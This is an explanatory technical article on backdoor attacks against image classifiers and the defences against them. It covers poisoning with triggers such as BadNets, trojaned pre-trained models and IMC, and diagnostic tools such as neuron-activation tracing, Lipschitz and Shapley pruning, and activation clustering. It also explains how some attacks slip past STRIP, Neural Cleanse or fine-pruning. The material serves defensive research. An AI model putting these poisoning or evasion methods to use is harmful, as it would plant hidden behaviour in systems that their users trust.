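# Diagnosing backdoor defences with feature similarity, neuron activations and attribution maps

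## Backdoors, defences and what success rates leave unexplained

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that an attacker has planted and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On every other input the model works as its users expect, so ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor. Researchers have built many backdoor attacks on image classifiers and many defences against them, and they usually score a defence by how often the trigger still works once the defence is in place. This score shows whether the defence worked on the attacks tested but not why, which makes it hard to predict how the defence would perform against a new attack. Researchers have a few diagnostic tools for finding the reason inside the network. They can trace which neurons the trigger activates, measure how similar the learned features of two models are, and compare maps of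 the image regions that drive a prediction.

### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. Suppose an attacker adds a small white square to the corner of some of the training photographs and changes their labels to "ship". A network trained on the altered data learns the ten classes in the normal way, and also learns that a white square in the corner means "ship". It classifies a plain picture of a dog as "dog", but classifies the same picture as "ship" once the square is added. The square is called the trigger, and "ship" is the target class. The plain photograph is a clean input, and the one with the square is a triggered input. The network is a trojaned model, while a network without a backdoor is a clean model.

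BadNets, an attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2017, works in essentially this way. It is a dirty-label attack because it changes the labels of the poisoned photographs. Clean-label attacks leave the labels correct, so a person checking the training data finds nothing odd.

Poisoning requires access to the training data. An attacker without it can tamper with a model and wait for someone to download it. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) focus on this route in *TrojanZoo*, and cite an estimate that in 2016 over 13.7% of deep-learning repositories on GitHub reused a pre-trained network. The victim typically keeps the downloaded network as a feature extractor, adds a small classifier on top, and trains the combination a little further on their own data. The attacker has trained the extractor so that triggered inputs should be classified as the target class and clean inputs should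 still get their correct labels.

Further training by the victim does not reliably remove the backdoor. When Pang and colleagues trained only the new classifier, the success rate of BadNets barely changed, from 72.4% to 72.3%. Retraining the whole network cut it to 30.4%, but a stronger attack, IMC (input-model co-optimisation), still succeeded 88.7% of the time. According to TrojanZoo's code documentation, IMC adjusts the trigger while the model is retraining. BadNets fixes its trigger in advance.

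Those percentages are attack success rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is

ASR = (triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class) / (all triggered inputs tested),

and it goes together with clean accuracy, the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. An attacker wants both to be high. With an opaque trigger on CIFAR-10, the BadNets models of Pang and colleagues had an ASR of 93.3% and a clean accuracy of 95.3%, against 95.4% for a clean model of the same design. Nobody would find that backdoor by checking accuracy. (At the other end of the scale, an ASR of about 10% on a ten-class problem is a failed attack, since roughly a tenth of the images would land in the target class anyway.)

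### Four families of defence and what each assumes

Pang and colleagues sort defences into four families by where they intervene. Each relies on some property of the attack and tends to fail when that property is missing.

Input reformation slightly alters every incoming image before the model classifies it, without trying to identify which images carry a trigger. Some methods add noise and average the predictions. Others shrink and re-enlarge the image, or pass it through an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs ordinary images. These methods assume that a triggered image still resembles its clean original in content, because the attacker wants it to go unnoticed, and that small changes to the image will disable the trigger.

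Input filtering tries to pick out triggered images, assuming that they differ measurably from clean ones. Activation clustering looks for a separate group among the activations inside the network. NEO covers one patch of the image after another and checks whether the prediction flips. STRIP blends in another image and measures how the prediction holds up. Which defences count as input filters is partly a matter of convention. TrojanZoo's *training_filtering* documentation page lists activation clustering as a way of cleaning training data, although the paper counts it as an input filter.

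Model sanitisation changes the weights of a model before use, whether or not the model has a backdoor. Adversarial retraining treats triggers as a kind of adversarial input (an input altered to cause an error) and trains the model to keep its answers consistent when inputs are slightly altered. Fine-pruning removes neurons that clean inputs rarely activate, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on them.

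Model inspection examines a trained model for signs of a backdoor and, if it finds any, tries to recover the target class and the trigger. The best-known method, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that makes the model assign images from all other classes to a given class, and repeats this for every class. The target class should need an unusually small change because the backdoor provides a shortcut into it. Other methods look for single neurons that raise the score of one class, or for explanation heatmaps that differ from those of clean models.

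The assumptions that defences make about attacks quickly become outdated. *Towards Effective and Robust Neural Trojan Defenses* (2022) argues that most defences assume too much about triggers and target classes, and that attacks with several triggers or several targets evade them.

### Two attacks that look alike from outside

Pang and colleagues ran eight attacks against twelve defences, using ten trojaned models for each attack and setting, and 100 pairs of clean and triggered inputs for each model. Their figures for BadNets and IMC, with one defence from each family, show that the result of one test does little to predict the result of another.

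| | BadNets | IMC |
|---|---|---|
| ASR without a defence | 93.3% | 100% |
| Clean accuracy without a defence | 95.3% | 95.5% |
| Input reformation: fall in ASR after an autoencoder | 6.0 points | 16.0 points |
| Input filtering: triggered inputs caught by STRIP | 7% | 99% |
| Model sanitisation: fall in ASR after adversarial retraining | 83.2 points | 89.7 points |
| Model inspection: anomaly score from Neural Cleanse (above 2 is suspicious) | 3.08 | 1.66 |

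BadNets and IMC have similar attack success rates and clean accuracy. STRIP detects nearly all of IMC's triggered inputs but almost none of BadNets'. Neural Cleanse detects BadNets, which scores well above its detection threshold, but misses IMC, which scores below it. Adversarial retraining reduces the success rates of both attacks to about chance, but it also lowers clean accuracy by about 11 points.

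The STRIP gap is too wide to be noise (the standard deviations are one and two points), so it needs an explanation, and that starts with the procedure. STRIP blends the incoming image with a series of clean ones and records how uncertain the model's predictions are. The defaults in TrojanZoo's *input_filtering* documentation are 64 blends at equal weight. The measure of uncertainty is entropy,

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

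where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i. Entropy is near zero when one class takes all the probability, and high when the probability is spread out. A blend of two ordinary photographs ought to leave the model uncertain. A blend with a working trigger in it ought not to, because the answer stays at the target class whatever the second photograph shows. STRIP therefore flags images whose blends have unusually low entropy, and Pang and colleagues fixed the threshold so that it would wrongly flag 5% of clean images.

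A filter that flagged images at random would catch 5% of the triggered ones at that setting, so STRIP's 7% on BadNets is barely better than chance. It may even be worse than chance, because the precision and accuracy figures in the paper's appendix imply a false-positive rate nearer 10% for both attacks.

The STRIP results in the December 2020 version of *TROJANZOO*, by Pang, Zhang and colleagues, fit badly with one of the paper's listed findings, that input filtering is more likely to catch attacks with a higher ASR. TrojanNN, an attack that tunes its trigger to excite chosen neurons, reached an ASR of 99.9%, but STRIP caught 13% of its inputs.

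The explanation that Pang and colleagues give for the high catch rate is that the IMC trigger dominates the blends. The arithmetic of blending makes the idea more exact. Write p for the trigger's pattern, x for the image that carries it, and x′ for the clean image that STRIP mixes in. Where the trigger sits, the blend is

½p + ½x′,

which is what a half-transparent trigger would look like on x′. Everywhere else the blend is a double exposure of x and x′. So STRIP is in effect a test of whether the trigger still works at half strength on a muddled picture. On the explanation given, the IMC trigger passes that test; the BadNets trigger, by implication, does not.

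This account is plausible, but most of its support is circular. Pang and colleagues infer that the trigger dominates the blends because STRIP detects it, but that detection is what needs explaining. They also point to agreement with their other experiments, and IMC did keep an ASR of 100% with an 80% transparent trigger, where BadNets dropped to 72.4%. In those runs, though, the faint trigger seems to have been part of the attack from the start, so they don't show how a model trained on an opaque trigger responds when the trigger is faded afterwards, as it is in STRIP.

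The 7% catch rate for BadNets is compatible with at least two explanations. At half strength, the trigger may no longer control the predictions, which then change with the second photograph. Or the trigger may still determine the prediction for most blends, but with less confidence, so the entropy stays above the threshold. In the second case the filter's threshold is badly placed, and a better one might fix the problem.

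Separating them would take measurements beyond the catch rate. The simplest is to count how many blends each model assigns to the target class and compare the entropies of those blends with those of blends made only from clean images. Fading the trigger step by step while keeping the rest of the image unchanged would show the trigger strength at which each backdoor stops working. One could also check whether a blend's activations stay close to those of the triggered image or move towards those of the clean one, and whether an attribution map (which shows how much each part of the image contributed to the prediction) still concentrates on the trigger.

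Pang and colleagues ran one experiment that bears on the cause. They retrained IMC models so that a faint trigger no longer worked while a strong one still did. If STRIP depends on the trigger still working at reduced strength, its catch rate should fall sharply after this retraining. With a 6-by-6-pixel trigger, it fell by more than 85 percentage points. This is better evidence than the original inference because they changed the supposed cause and measured the effect. However, the experiment covered only IMC, and retraining may have altered other things in the model. The 7% on BadNets still has no tested explanation.

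### The comparison that the tools share

A diagnosis using activation tracing, feature comparison or attribution maps starts with a clean model and a trojaned model, each given clean and triggered versions of the same images. Applying a defence adds a third model.

| | Clean input | Triggered input |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | Ordinary behaviour | Effect of the trigger as a mere change of pixels |
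| Trojaned model | Side effects of planting the backdoor | The backdoor at work |
| Defended model | Damage done by the defence | What the defence left of the backdoor |

The clean model's row is a control. A white square slightly changes any network's activations because it changes the image, so only the part of the change that the clean model lacks can count as a sign of the backdoor. Later work turns this reasoning into a numerical decomposition of the four upper cells. The control is imperfect because two clean models trained separately also differ from each other. A difference between a clean and a trojaned model therefore means little without knowing the size of that ordinary variation.

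A low ASR most needs checking in the bottom row. After adversarial retraining, IMC's ASR was about 10%. The backdoor may be gone, or it may survive in the features but no longer affect the final layer's output. Strictly speaking, only sanitisation produces a defended model. Input reformation doesn't change the weights, so the useful comparison is between the triggered image before and after alteration, in the same trojaned model. For a filter or an inspector, the statistic behind its decisions, such as STRIP's entropy, needs explaining.

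An investigator needs the trigger to fill in the right-hand column, so the column can serve as a diagnostic but not as a detector. A diagnostic explains an outcome and may use everything known about the attack, including the trigger and the matching clean image, whereas a detector has to work without them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) defines the detector's task as finding out whether some trigger would cause a given trained model to misclassify, and what that trigger looks like. A large difference between triggered and clean activations can be excellent for diagnosis but useless for detection, because a defender who lacks the trigger cannot produce the triggered activations.

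NEO counts as a detector, but according to TrojanZoo's documentation, it assumes that the defender knows the size of the trigger. The implementation reads that size from the attack itself, so NEO's 29% catch rate on BadNets relies partly on information that a real defender would not have.

### Where the tools come from

TrojanZoo, an open-source platform for running backdoor attacks and defences under the same conditions, brought the three kinds of analysis together. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Zhejiang University started it. The first version of the paper, from December 2020, lists 12 attacks and 15 defences, and the version published at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2022 lists 8 attacks and 14 defences. TrojanZoo still had the most defences of the six toolkits, including BackdoorBench, that Mercier, Smolin and colleagues (2023) compared. It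 covers only image classification, and its experiments use VGG, ResNet and DenseNet convolutional networks. Its choice of defences assumes that the victim receives a finished model from someone else, so it leaves out methods for removing poisoned training data.

Both versions of the paper list the same three ways to study how attacks and defences interact: measuring feature-space similarity, tracing neural activation patterns and comparing attribution maps. The feature space is the space of activation vectors that one layer of the network produces. Pang and colleagues give a formula and a table of results for activation tracing, and an experiment on paired inputs for attribution maps. They do not define feature-space similarity or report any results from it in the main text, the appendices or the 2020 version, and the readme in the TrojanZoo repository does not describe the measure.

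The paper does not specify which measure Pang and colleagues had in mind for comparing two models. The closest it comes is in two of the attacks. One pulls the internal representation of triggered inputs towards the average representation of the target class, and the other trains the model until a second network cannot distinguish the representations of triggered inputs from those of clean ones. Both show that distance in feature space mattered to backdoor designers, but neither is a way to compare two models.

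## Tracing which neurons a trigger activates

When the white square changes a trojaned model's answer from "dog" to "ship", some neurons between the input and the output must have changed their activity. An investigator who has the trigger can identify them. It is harder to show that those neurons cause the wrong answer, and harder still to remove the backdoor by deleting them.

### Ranking and subtracting activations

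The investigator picks a layer, runs a set of clean images through the model and records how strongly each neuron in the layer responds. In a convolutional layer, a "neuron" usually means a channel, the grid of values that one filter produces across the image. The investigator then runs the same images with the trigger added, so that only the trigger differs between the two runs. The investigator can rank the neurons under each condition and compare the rankings, or subtract one recording from the other.

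Pang and colleagues rank. They take the penultimate layer, whose output goes straight into the final classifier, and list the k most active neurons on clean inputs (N_c) and on triggered inputs (N_t). The neuron-separation ratio is

NSR = 1 − |N_c ∩ N_t| / |N_c ∪ N_t|.

The fraction is the Jaccard index, which is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. An NSR of 0 means the lists are identical, and an NSR of 1 means they share no neurons.

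Subtracting gives the trigger-activated change (TAC). Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, introduced it and defined it for channel k as

TACₖ = average over images x of ‖Fₖ(x) − Fₖ(x with trigger)‖₂,

where Fₖ(x) is the channel's output and the double bars take the length of the difference. A length cannot be negative, so this version shows how far a channel moves but not in which direction. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, keep the sign: they subtract the clean activation from the triggered one and average the results. The two versions can disagree. If the trigger pushes a neuron up by 3 on half the images and down by 3 on the other half, its TAC is 3 by the first definition and 0 by the second.

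An invented layer of ten neurons shows how the measures behave.

| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation, clean | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average activation, triggered | 4 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| TAC (signed) | −5 | −5 | −5 | 0 | +2 | +1 | +5 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

With k = 5, the clean list is neurons 1 to 5 and the triggered list is neurons 4 to 8. They share two of eight distinct neurons, so NSR = 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. For the same recordings, NSR is 1 with k = 2, because the lists have nothing in common, and 0 with k = 8, because both lists contain neurons 1 to 8. Pang and colleagues don't state their k, so a reader can compare their NSR values with one another but not with those of a different study.

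TAC needs no k, and it keeps differences that ranking discards. At k = 5, neurons 6 and 8 both join the triggered list, although one neuron's activation rose by 1 and the other's by 8. The activations of neurons 1 to 3 each fell by 5, which may matter as much as a rise if those neurons supported the correct answer.

The results also depend on which layer is measured. In a first layer with 3-by-3 filters, a 3-by-3 trigger on a CIFAR-10 image can affect at most 25 of the 1,024 positions in each channel. A channel's average therefore barely changes, and an NSR based on those averages would be close to zero with or without a backdoor. Later layers combine information from across the image. When Zheng and colleagues plotted TAC layer by layer for a ResNet-18 network backdoored with BadNets, a few channels had extremely high values, but only in some layers. Iwahana and colleagues measure TAC in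 the penultimate layer because the effects of earlier layers accumulate there. Measuring there shows the backdoor's total effect but is poorly suited to finding where that effect starts.

### Fine-pruning and its assumption

Computing TAC requires the trigger, so Zheng and colleagues present it as a way to study backdoors and rule it out as a defence. A defender needs a substitute that works on clean images alone. Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg proposed in 2018, uses inactivity. The defender removes the neurons that respond least to clean images, then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data. Fine-tuning restores lost accuracy and is also meant to counter attackers who planned for the pruning.

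Fine-pruning assumes that the network has spare capacity and that the backdoor occupies it. In the invented layer, pruning the three neurons least active on clean images removes neurons 8, 9 and 10. Neuron 8 responds most strongly to the trigger, but neurons 9 and 10 had no part in the backdoor, and neuron 7, which did, remains. If neuron 8 had also been highly active on clean images, fine-pruning would have kept it.

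### Neuron separation before and after fine-pruning

Pang and colleagues measured NSR before and after fine-pruning for six attacks: BadNets, TrojanNN, IMC, the reflection backdoor, the latent backdoor and adversarial backdoor embedding (ABE). The reflection backdoor uses the reflection of another image as its trigger. Of the two feature-space attacks, the latent backdoor imitates the average features of the target class, and ABE disguises triggered features as clean ones.

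| | NSR before | NSR after | ASR before | Fall in ASR | ASR left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – | – |
| BadNets | 0.59 | 0.20 | 93.3% | 82.9 points | 10.4% |
| TrojanNN | 0.61 | 0.19 | 99.9% | 86.5 points | 13.4% |
| Reflection backdoor | 0.65 | 0.27 | 99.8% | 89.1 points | 10.7% |
| ABE | 0.54 | 0.18 | 95.3% | 84.5 points | 10.8% |
| Latent backdoor | 0.61 | 0.37 | 100% | 27.6 points | 72.4% |
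| IMC | 0.64 | 0.38 | 100% | 26.9 points | 73.1% |

Before fine-pruning, every trojaned model has a value far above the clean model's 0.03. Even ABE, which is designed to make triggered features look ordinary, has a value of 0.54. These values do not predict how much fine-pruning will reduce ASR. TrojanNN and the latent backdoor both start at 0.61, but fine-pruning reduces ASR by 86.5 points for one and 27.6 for the other.

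After fine-pruning, the NSR is lower for the four attacks that the defence largely defeated (0.18 to 0.27) than for the two that survived (0.37 and 0.38). Since both lists have length k, the fraction of neurons they share is 2(1 − NSR)/(2 − NSR). The clean and triggered lists share roughly 52% to 63% of their neurons before the defence. Afterwards, they share about 84% to 90% for the defeated attacks and 77% for the survivors.

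This reading combines two of the paper's tables, neither of which gives the trigger's size or transparency. The attack success rates (ASRs) in the defence table suggest an opaque trigger. BadNets starts at 93.3% there, close to the 94.5% in a run where Pang and colleagues specify an opaque 3-by-3 trigger and far from the 72.4% it reached with the faint one. The NSR table offers no similar clue, but some experiments reported near it use BadNets models with an ASR of 72.4%, so the two tables may describe different models.

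Six attacks is also a very small sample. If NSR after the defence were unrelated to survival, the two surviving attacks would still have the two highest values by chance one time in fifteen. Among the other four, a higher NSR doesn't go with a higher remaining ASR; the reflection backdoor has the highest NSR of the four but nearly the lowest ASR. The Targeted Backdoor attack, which places its trigger at random positions, would have been a useful intermediate case because fine-pruning cut its ASR by 38 points to 58.7%, but it has no NSR value.

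Another reason for the two numbers to move together is that the final classifier computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the penultimate activations. A triggered image of a dog can be classified as "ship" only if those activations have changed. Clean photographs of a ship and a dog would presumably also have different top neurons. A high NSR may therefore partly reflect the change in predicted class, whatever caused it, and the value after a defence is closer to a second measurement of the outcome than to a forecast. Comparing clean images of the target class with clean images of other classes would show how much of the separation occurs without a trigger.

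ASR misses the separation that remains in models whose backdoors were defeated. Their success rates are near the 10% expected by chance, but their NSR is still six to nine times that of the clean model. If a tenth of the triggered BadNets images kept the full separation of 0.59 and the rest fell to the clean model's 0.03, the average would be about 0.09, but Pang and colleagues measured 0.20. This calculation assumes that NSR is an average over images, which their definition leaves open. The features seem to keep some response to the trigger even after the trigger no longer determines the model's prediction. The backdoor existence coefficient (BEC), a later score that uses TAC, addresses this possibility directly.

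### Why two attacks survived

Pang and colleagues explain why some attacks survive pruning by how they optimise. TrojanNN tunes its trigger to selected neurons, while IMC and the latent backdoor optimise over all neurons, which is supposed to make them immune to pruning. But elsewhere in the paper, they propose that IMC and the latent backdoor tend to embed their triggers in a few neurons, to explain why ABS located these two attacks' triggers better than its rivals did. ABS is an inspection method that looks for single neurons able to raise one class's score and reconstructs the trigger from the most abnormal one.

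The two accounts are compatible if clean images also strongly activate those few neurons, because fine-pruning would then never remove them. Measuring the clean activity of the highest-TAC neurons in an IMC model would show whether they do. The NSR table can't be used to check this because it gives only one number for the whole layer.

The difference between the attacks could also come from fine-tuning, with pruning hardly mattering. When Pang and colleagues retrained the whole network without pruning, the attacks split the same way as under fine-pruning. IMC largely survived, as noted earlier, and the latent backdoor kept an ASR of 95.3%, while TrojanNN fell to 27.1% and the reflection backdoor to 12.4%. Fine-pruning did bring IMC and the latent backdoor lower than retraining did, to 72% and 73%, but the retraining runs appear to have used the fainter trigger, so the difference isn't a clean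 estimate of what pruning adds. An experiment with pruning but no fine-tuning is still needed to measure the effect of pruning alone.

Zheng and colleagues compared fine-pruning with plain fine-tuning, giving each method 500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The average ASR remaining over seven attacks was 39.3% after fine-pruning and 36.1% after fine-tuning, which would make the pruning step useless. But one row of the table looks wrong. They write that fine-pruning had the best result against a clean-label attack, yet in the table it has the worst, 93.21%, compared with 0.39% for fine-tuning. If those two entries were swapped, the correct averages are 26.0% for fine-pruning and 49.3% for fine-tuning, which reverses the conclusion. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes, fine-pruning did better on average (47.2% against 55.9%), but the results varied widely between attacks. Against TrojanNN,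 the ASR was 99.6% after fine-pruning and 3.5% after fine-tuning. Against an attack with input-dependent triggers, it was 0.2% after fine-pruning and 89.9% after fine-tuning.

### The same defence in four studies

Fine-pruning's success against BadNets in TrojanZoo does not carry over to other experiments. Guan, Liang and He (2023), in *Test-Time Backdoor Defense via Detecting and Repairing*, and Iwahana and colleagues both used fine-pruning as a baseline for their own methods. All four results below come from CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18-type networks.

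| | BadNets ASR before | BadNets ASR after fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.3% | 10.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 100% | 3.0% |
| Guan and colleagues | 90.2% | 51.5% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 100% | 100% |

The settings differ, which could matter a lot. Pang and colleagues set the pruning ratio to 0.95 and Iwahana and colleagues set it to 0.2, while Zheng and colleagues tuned it for the best result. Zheng and colleagues used a 3-by-3 patch as the trigger, and Iwahana and colleagues used a small picture of a sunflower. A pruning ratio of 0.2 may be too low to reach the neurons that carry BadNets. But in the same experiments, that ratio was enough to bring TrojanNN down to 2.1% and three attacks with subtler triggers to below 1%.

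Changing the dataset has just as large an effect. With the same ratio on GTSRB, a dataset of 43 kinds of traffic sign, the TrojanNN figure rises from 2.1% to 99.99%, and the average over six attacks rises from 19.6% to 65.4%. Since a backdoor can sit in quiet neurons in one trained network but not in another, this is probably not a property of the attack. An investigator has to check the model at hand, and the obvious way is to plot each neuron's TAC against its activity on clean inputs and see whether the quiet neurons have the high TAC values.

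### Activity and contribution

Even a perfect list of the neurons that respond to a trigger would not show which ones produce the wrong answer. In the penultimate layer the difference is easy to write down. The margin by which the target class t beats the true class y changes, when the trigger is added, by

Σᵢ (w_{t,i} − w_{y,i}) · Δaᵢ,

where Δaᵢ is the change in neuron i and the w's are its weights in the final classifier. Averaged over images of one class, Δaᵢ is the signed TAC. Suppose neuron 8 in the invented layer, which rises by 8, has a weight difference of 0.1. It adds 0.8 to the margin. Neuron 7 rises by only 5, but with a weight difference of 1 it adds 5. Neuron 1 falls by 5, and if it was evidence for the true class, with a weight difference of −1, its fall adds another 5. Ranking by TAC puts neuron 8 first, although it contributes least of the three.

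No such sum exists for earlier layers, where a neuron's effect depends on the activations of other neurons. One can remove a neuron and measure the change in ASR, but this can miss neurons that duplicate each other. If neurons a and b are each enough to trigger the backdoor, removing either one alone leaves the ASR at 100%, so both would appear irrelevant to the backdoor.

Shapley values, from game theory, deal with this by averaging over all the circumstances in which a neuron might be missing. Let V(S) be the model's performance when only the neurons in S are working. The Shapley value of neuron i is the average, over every order in which the neurons could join, of

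V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S),

where S is the set of neurons that joined before i. If a joins first, the ASR goes from 0 to 1; if it joins second, nothing changes. Its Shapley value is ½, and so is b's. A third neuron that responds loudly to the trigger but never affects the ASR gets 0.

A real network has too many possible removal orders to try them all, so Guan and colleagues estimate the average by sampling. In each round, they remove neurons one at a time in a random order, record each change in performance, and stop once performance has collapsed and further removals make no difference. They report that 40 rounds are enough to locate backdoor neurons.

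A neuron can also contribute to both the backdoor and ordinary classification, which a single score would hide. Guan and colleagues therefore compute two scores for each neuron, one for its effect on ASR and one for its effect on clean accuracy. They prune only neurons that rank high on the first and low on the second. For the accuracy score, they average the absolute size of each change, because large gains and losses from removing the same neuron could otherwise cancel out and make it look unimportant.

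On CIFAR-10, this reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 88.2% to 2.3%, while fine-pruning reduced it only to 66.1%. On VGG19, a different type of network, the average ASR was 2.6% with this method and 83.1% with fine-pruning. The method lowered clean accuracy by about two and a half points in both cases, while fine-pruning did not lower it.

This comparison is uneven, though, because Guan and colleagues assume a defender who is already receiving triggered images, while fine-pruning uses only clean images. Their method first picks out the suspicious images in a batch of 100, then scores neurons on those. On VGG19, they ran the Shapley pruning with two different detectors of triggered images. With their own detector, 2.6% of the attack remained, compared with 65.6% with TeCo, an older detector that works badly on that network. Good neuron scores therefore depend heavily on having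 the right images to score them on, and some of the advantage over fine-pruning must come from having those images. A fair test of Shapley values would rank neurons by TAC and by Shapley value on the same triggered images, remove equal numbers, and compare the results. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes both neuron activation and Shapley values among its 18 analysis tools.

### Removing the ranked neurons

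Two sets of experiments chose which neurons to remove using substitutes for TAC that can be calculated without the trigger. Zheng and colleagues use an upper bound on each channel's Lipschitz constant, calculated from the weights alone. The constant limits how much the channel's output can change for a given change in the image. In their BadNets model, most of the channels with extreme TAC also had an abnormally high bound. Their defence, channel Lipschitzness pruning (CLP), removes every channel whose bound is more than a chosen number of standard deviations above its layer's average (three by default on CIFAR-10). It does no fine-tuning.

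In their tests, CLP lowered the average ASR on CIFAR-10 from 98.7% to 2.8% and reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. As they lowered the threshold, the ASR collapsed well before clean accuracy began to fall, as one would expect if a small group of channels carries the backdoor and does little else. The gap between these two thresholds was narrowest for the clean-label attack.

Iwahana and colleagues got weaker results from the same defence at the same threshold. After CLP pruning, the ASR for BadNets was still 33.1% on CIFAR-10 and 93.0% on GTSRB. For WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the image, the ASR after pruning was 100% and the clean accuracy 10.2%. This probably reflects the network breaking down more than the backdoor surviving, because a ten-class model that always predicts the target class would get about the same scores. Zheng and colleagues also saw the ASR rise sharply when they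 pruned nearly everything.

The stand-in that Iwahana and colleagues propose comes from the penultimate layer. For each class k they look for the smallest shift s in activations that would send every clean image into that class:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (wₖ − wⱼ)ᵀ(x̂ᵢ + s) ≥ 0 for every image i and every other class j,

where x̂ᵢ is the image's vector of penultimate activations. A trigger also sends any image into the target class, so the shift for that class ought to resemble the TAC vector, and in their CIFAR-10 plots the two do correlate strongly. Part of their argument for this is shaky. They reason that a trigger too small to notice in the image must also cause a small change in the features, whereas CLP rests on the opposite idea, that backdoor channels react strongly to small changes in the image. The correlation is better support than the argument.

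They then pruned the neurons that this shift ranked highest, fine-tuned the network on clean data, and recorded the ASR after each step.

| ASR | Before | After pruning | After pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 37.7% | 100% |
| TrojanNN, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 69.9% | 97.9% |
| WaNet, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | 37.0% | 20.2% |
| BadNets, GTSRB | 100% | 0.3% | 98.8% |

On GTSRB, pruning appeared to eliminate BadNets, but fine-tuning on clean images then restored almost all of it. The pruned neurons evidently mattered, since the attack failed without them, but enough of the backdoor must have survived for clean images alone to bring it back. Perhaps the earlier layers still responded to the trigger and fine-tuning reconnected them to the output through other neurons, or perhaps the pruned neurons became active again. An ASR measured straight after pruning can therefore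 be very misleading. WaNet's ASR, by contrast, fell further during fine-tuning.

Pruning also lowered the clean accuracy of the BadNets model on CIFAR-10 from 93.8% to 88.9%. Removing any fifth of the neurons would cause some of that drop, but it fits the idea that neurons with high TAC also help classify clean images.

Using the whole shift worked much better than using it to rank neurons. When Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned the network to give the correct answer even with the shift added, the average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.4%, compared with 46.0% for pruning and 47.9% for pruning followed by fine-tuning. This suggests that the backdoor acts through a pattern spread across too many neurons to remove by pruning them individually. Later studies look for this pattern in directions and sparse features.

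Their data give another reason for caution about targeting high-TAC neurons. They checked how well several pruning defences pick out the neurons with the highest TAC in the penultimate layer. Reconstructive neuron pruning, another defence designed to identify backdoor neurons, did this well on CIFAR-10 and poorly on TinyImageNet. Yet it removed backdoors better on TinyImageNet, where it left an average ASR of 11.2%, compared with 62.7% on CIFAR-10. The overlap was measured in only one layer, and the defence may have pruned the relevant neurons in other layers.

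## Separating clean and triggered inputs inside one model

NSR and TAC compare a picture of a dog with the same picture plus the white square. An investigator can also compare the triggered dog with genuine photographs of ships. The trojaned model classifies both as ships, but it may represent them differently internally. A trigger can move a dog's features a long way, which gives a high NSR, and still place them among the features of genuine ships. So ABE's high NSR is not evidence that its disguise failed.

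In many trojaned models, clean and triggered inputs form separate clusters in a late layer, even when the model assigns them to the same class. For example, genuine ships form one cluster, and triggered images that the model classifies as "ship" form another. Researchers call this latent separability because it appears in the hidden ("latent") layers. Several defences use it to find poisoned images in a training set, so they suit a victim who trains on untrusted data.

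### Why the groups separate

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, point out that a backdoored model can label a clean image of a ship and a triggered image of a dog as "ship" for different reasons. It relies on ship features in the clean image, while in the triggered image it finds dog features together with the trigger, and the late layers reflect both.

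In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) offer two more explanations, which they present as heuristics. A small square has to outweigh everything in the picture that points to "dog", so the model may learn an exaggerated response to it that no genuine ship produces. Or the model may learn the backdoor as a shortcut, a separate rule that has little to do with recognising ships, so training does not push it to represent the two groups alike. Both explanations could apply to the same model.

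The final classifier can give an image of a ship and a triggered image of a dog identical scores even when their activations are far apart, though they need not be. Its predicted probabilities depend only on the differences between the class scores, and ten classes have nine independent differences. In a layer of 512 neurons, the activations can therefore change in at least 503 independent directions without affecting the prediction.

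### Activation clustering

Chen and colleagues built a defence on this idea. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the last hidden layer's activations for every training image, sorts the images by label, and reduces the activations to a few dimensions. The k-means algorithm then divides each class into two clusters. It places two centres, assigns every image to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its images' activations, and repeats the last two steps.

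K-means returns two clusters whether or not the class contains poison, so the defender still has to decide whether the split indicates poisoning. The usual test compares the clusters' sizes. A uniform class tends to split into two clusters of similar size, while a poisoned class should split into a large one and a small one. In their experiments, Qi and colleagues removed any cluster that contained less than 35% of its class.

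Guo, Tondi and Barni (2023), in *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis*, varied the poisoned share of the target class on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They used a dirty-label attack with a 3-by-3-pixel trigger. The AUC in the table summarises the trade-off between detections and false alarms across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect detection and 0.5 is guessing.

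| Poisoned share of the class | 2.5% | 5% | 9.6% | 18.6% | 35.9% | 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of activation clustering | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.757 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.001 |
| Poisoned images caught at a fixed threshold | 0% | 10% | 40% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

The two zeros on the right occur despite nearly perfect separation of the images. At 35.9%, the smaller k-means cluster was too big to count as suspicious. At 55%, the clean images were in the minority, so the method labelled them as poisoned. The AUC of 0.001 there means the division was nearly perfect but the labels were reversed.

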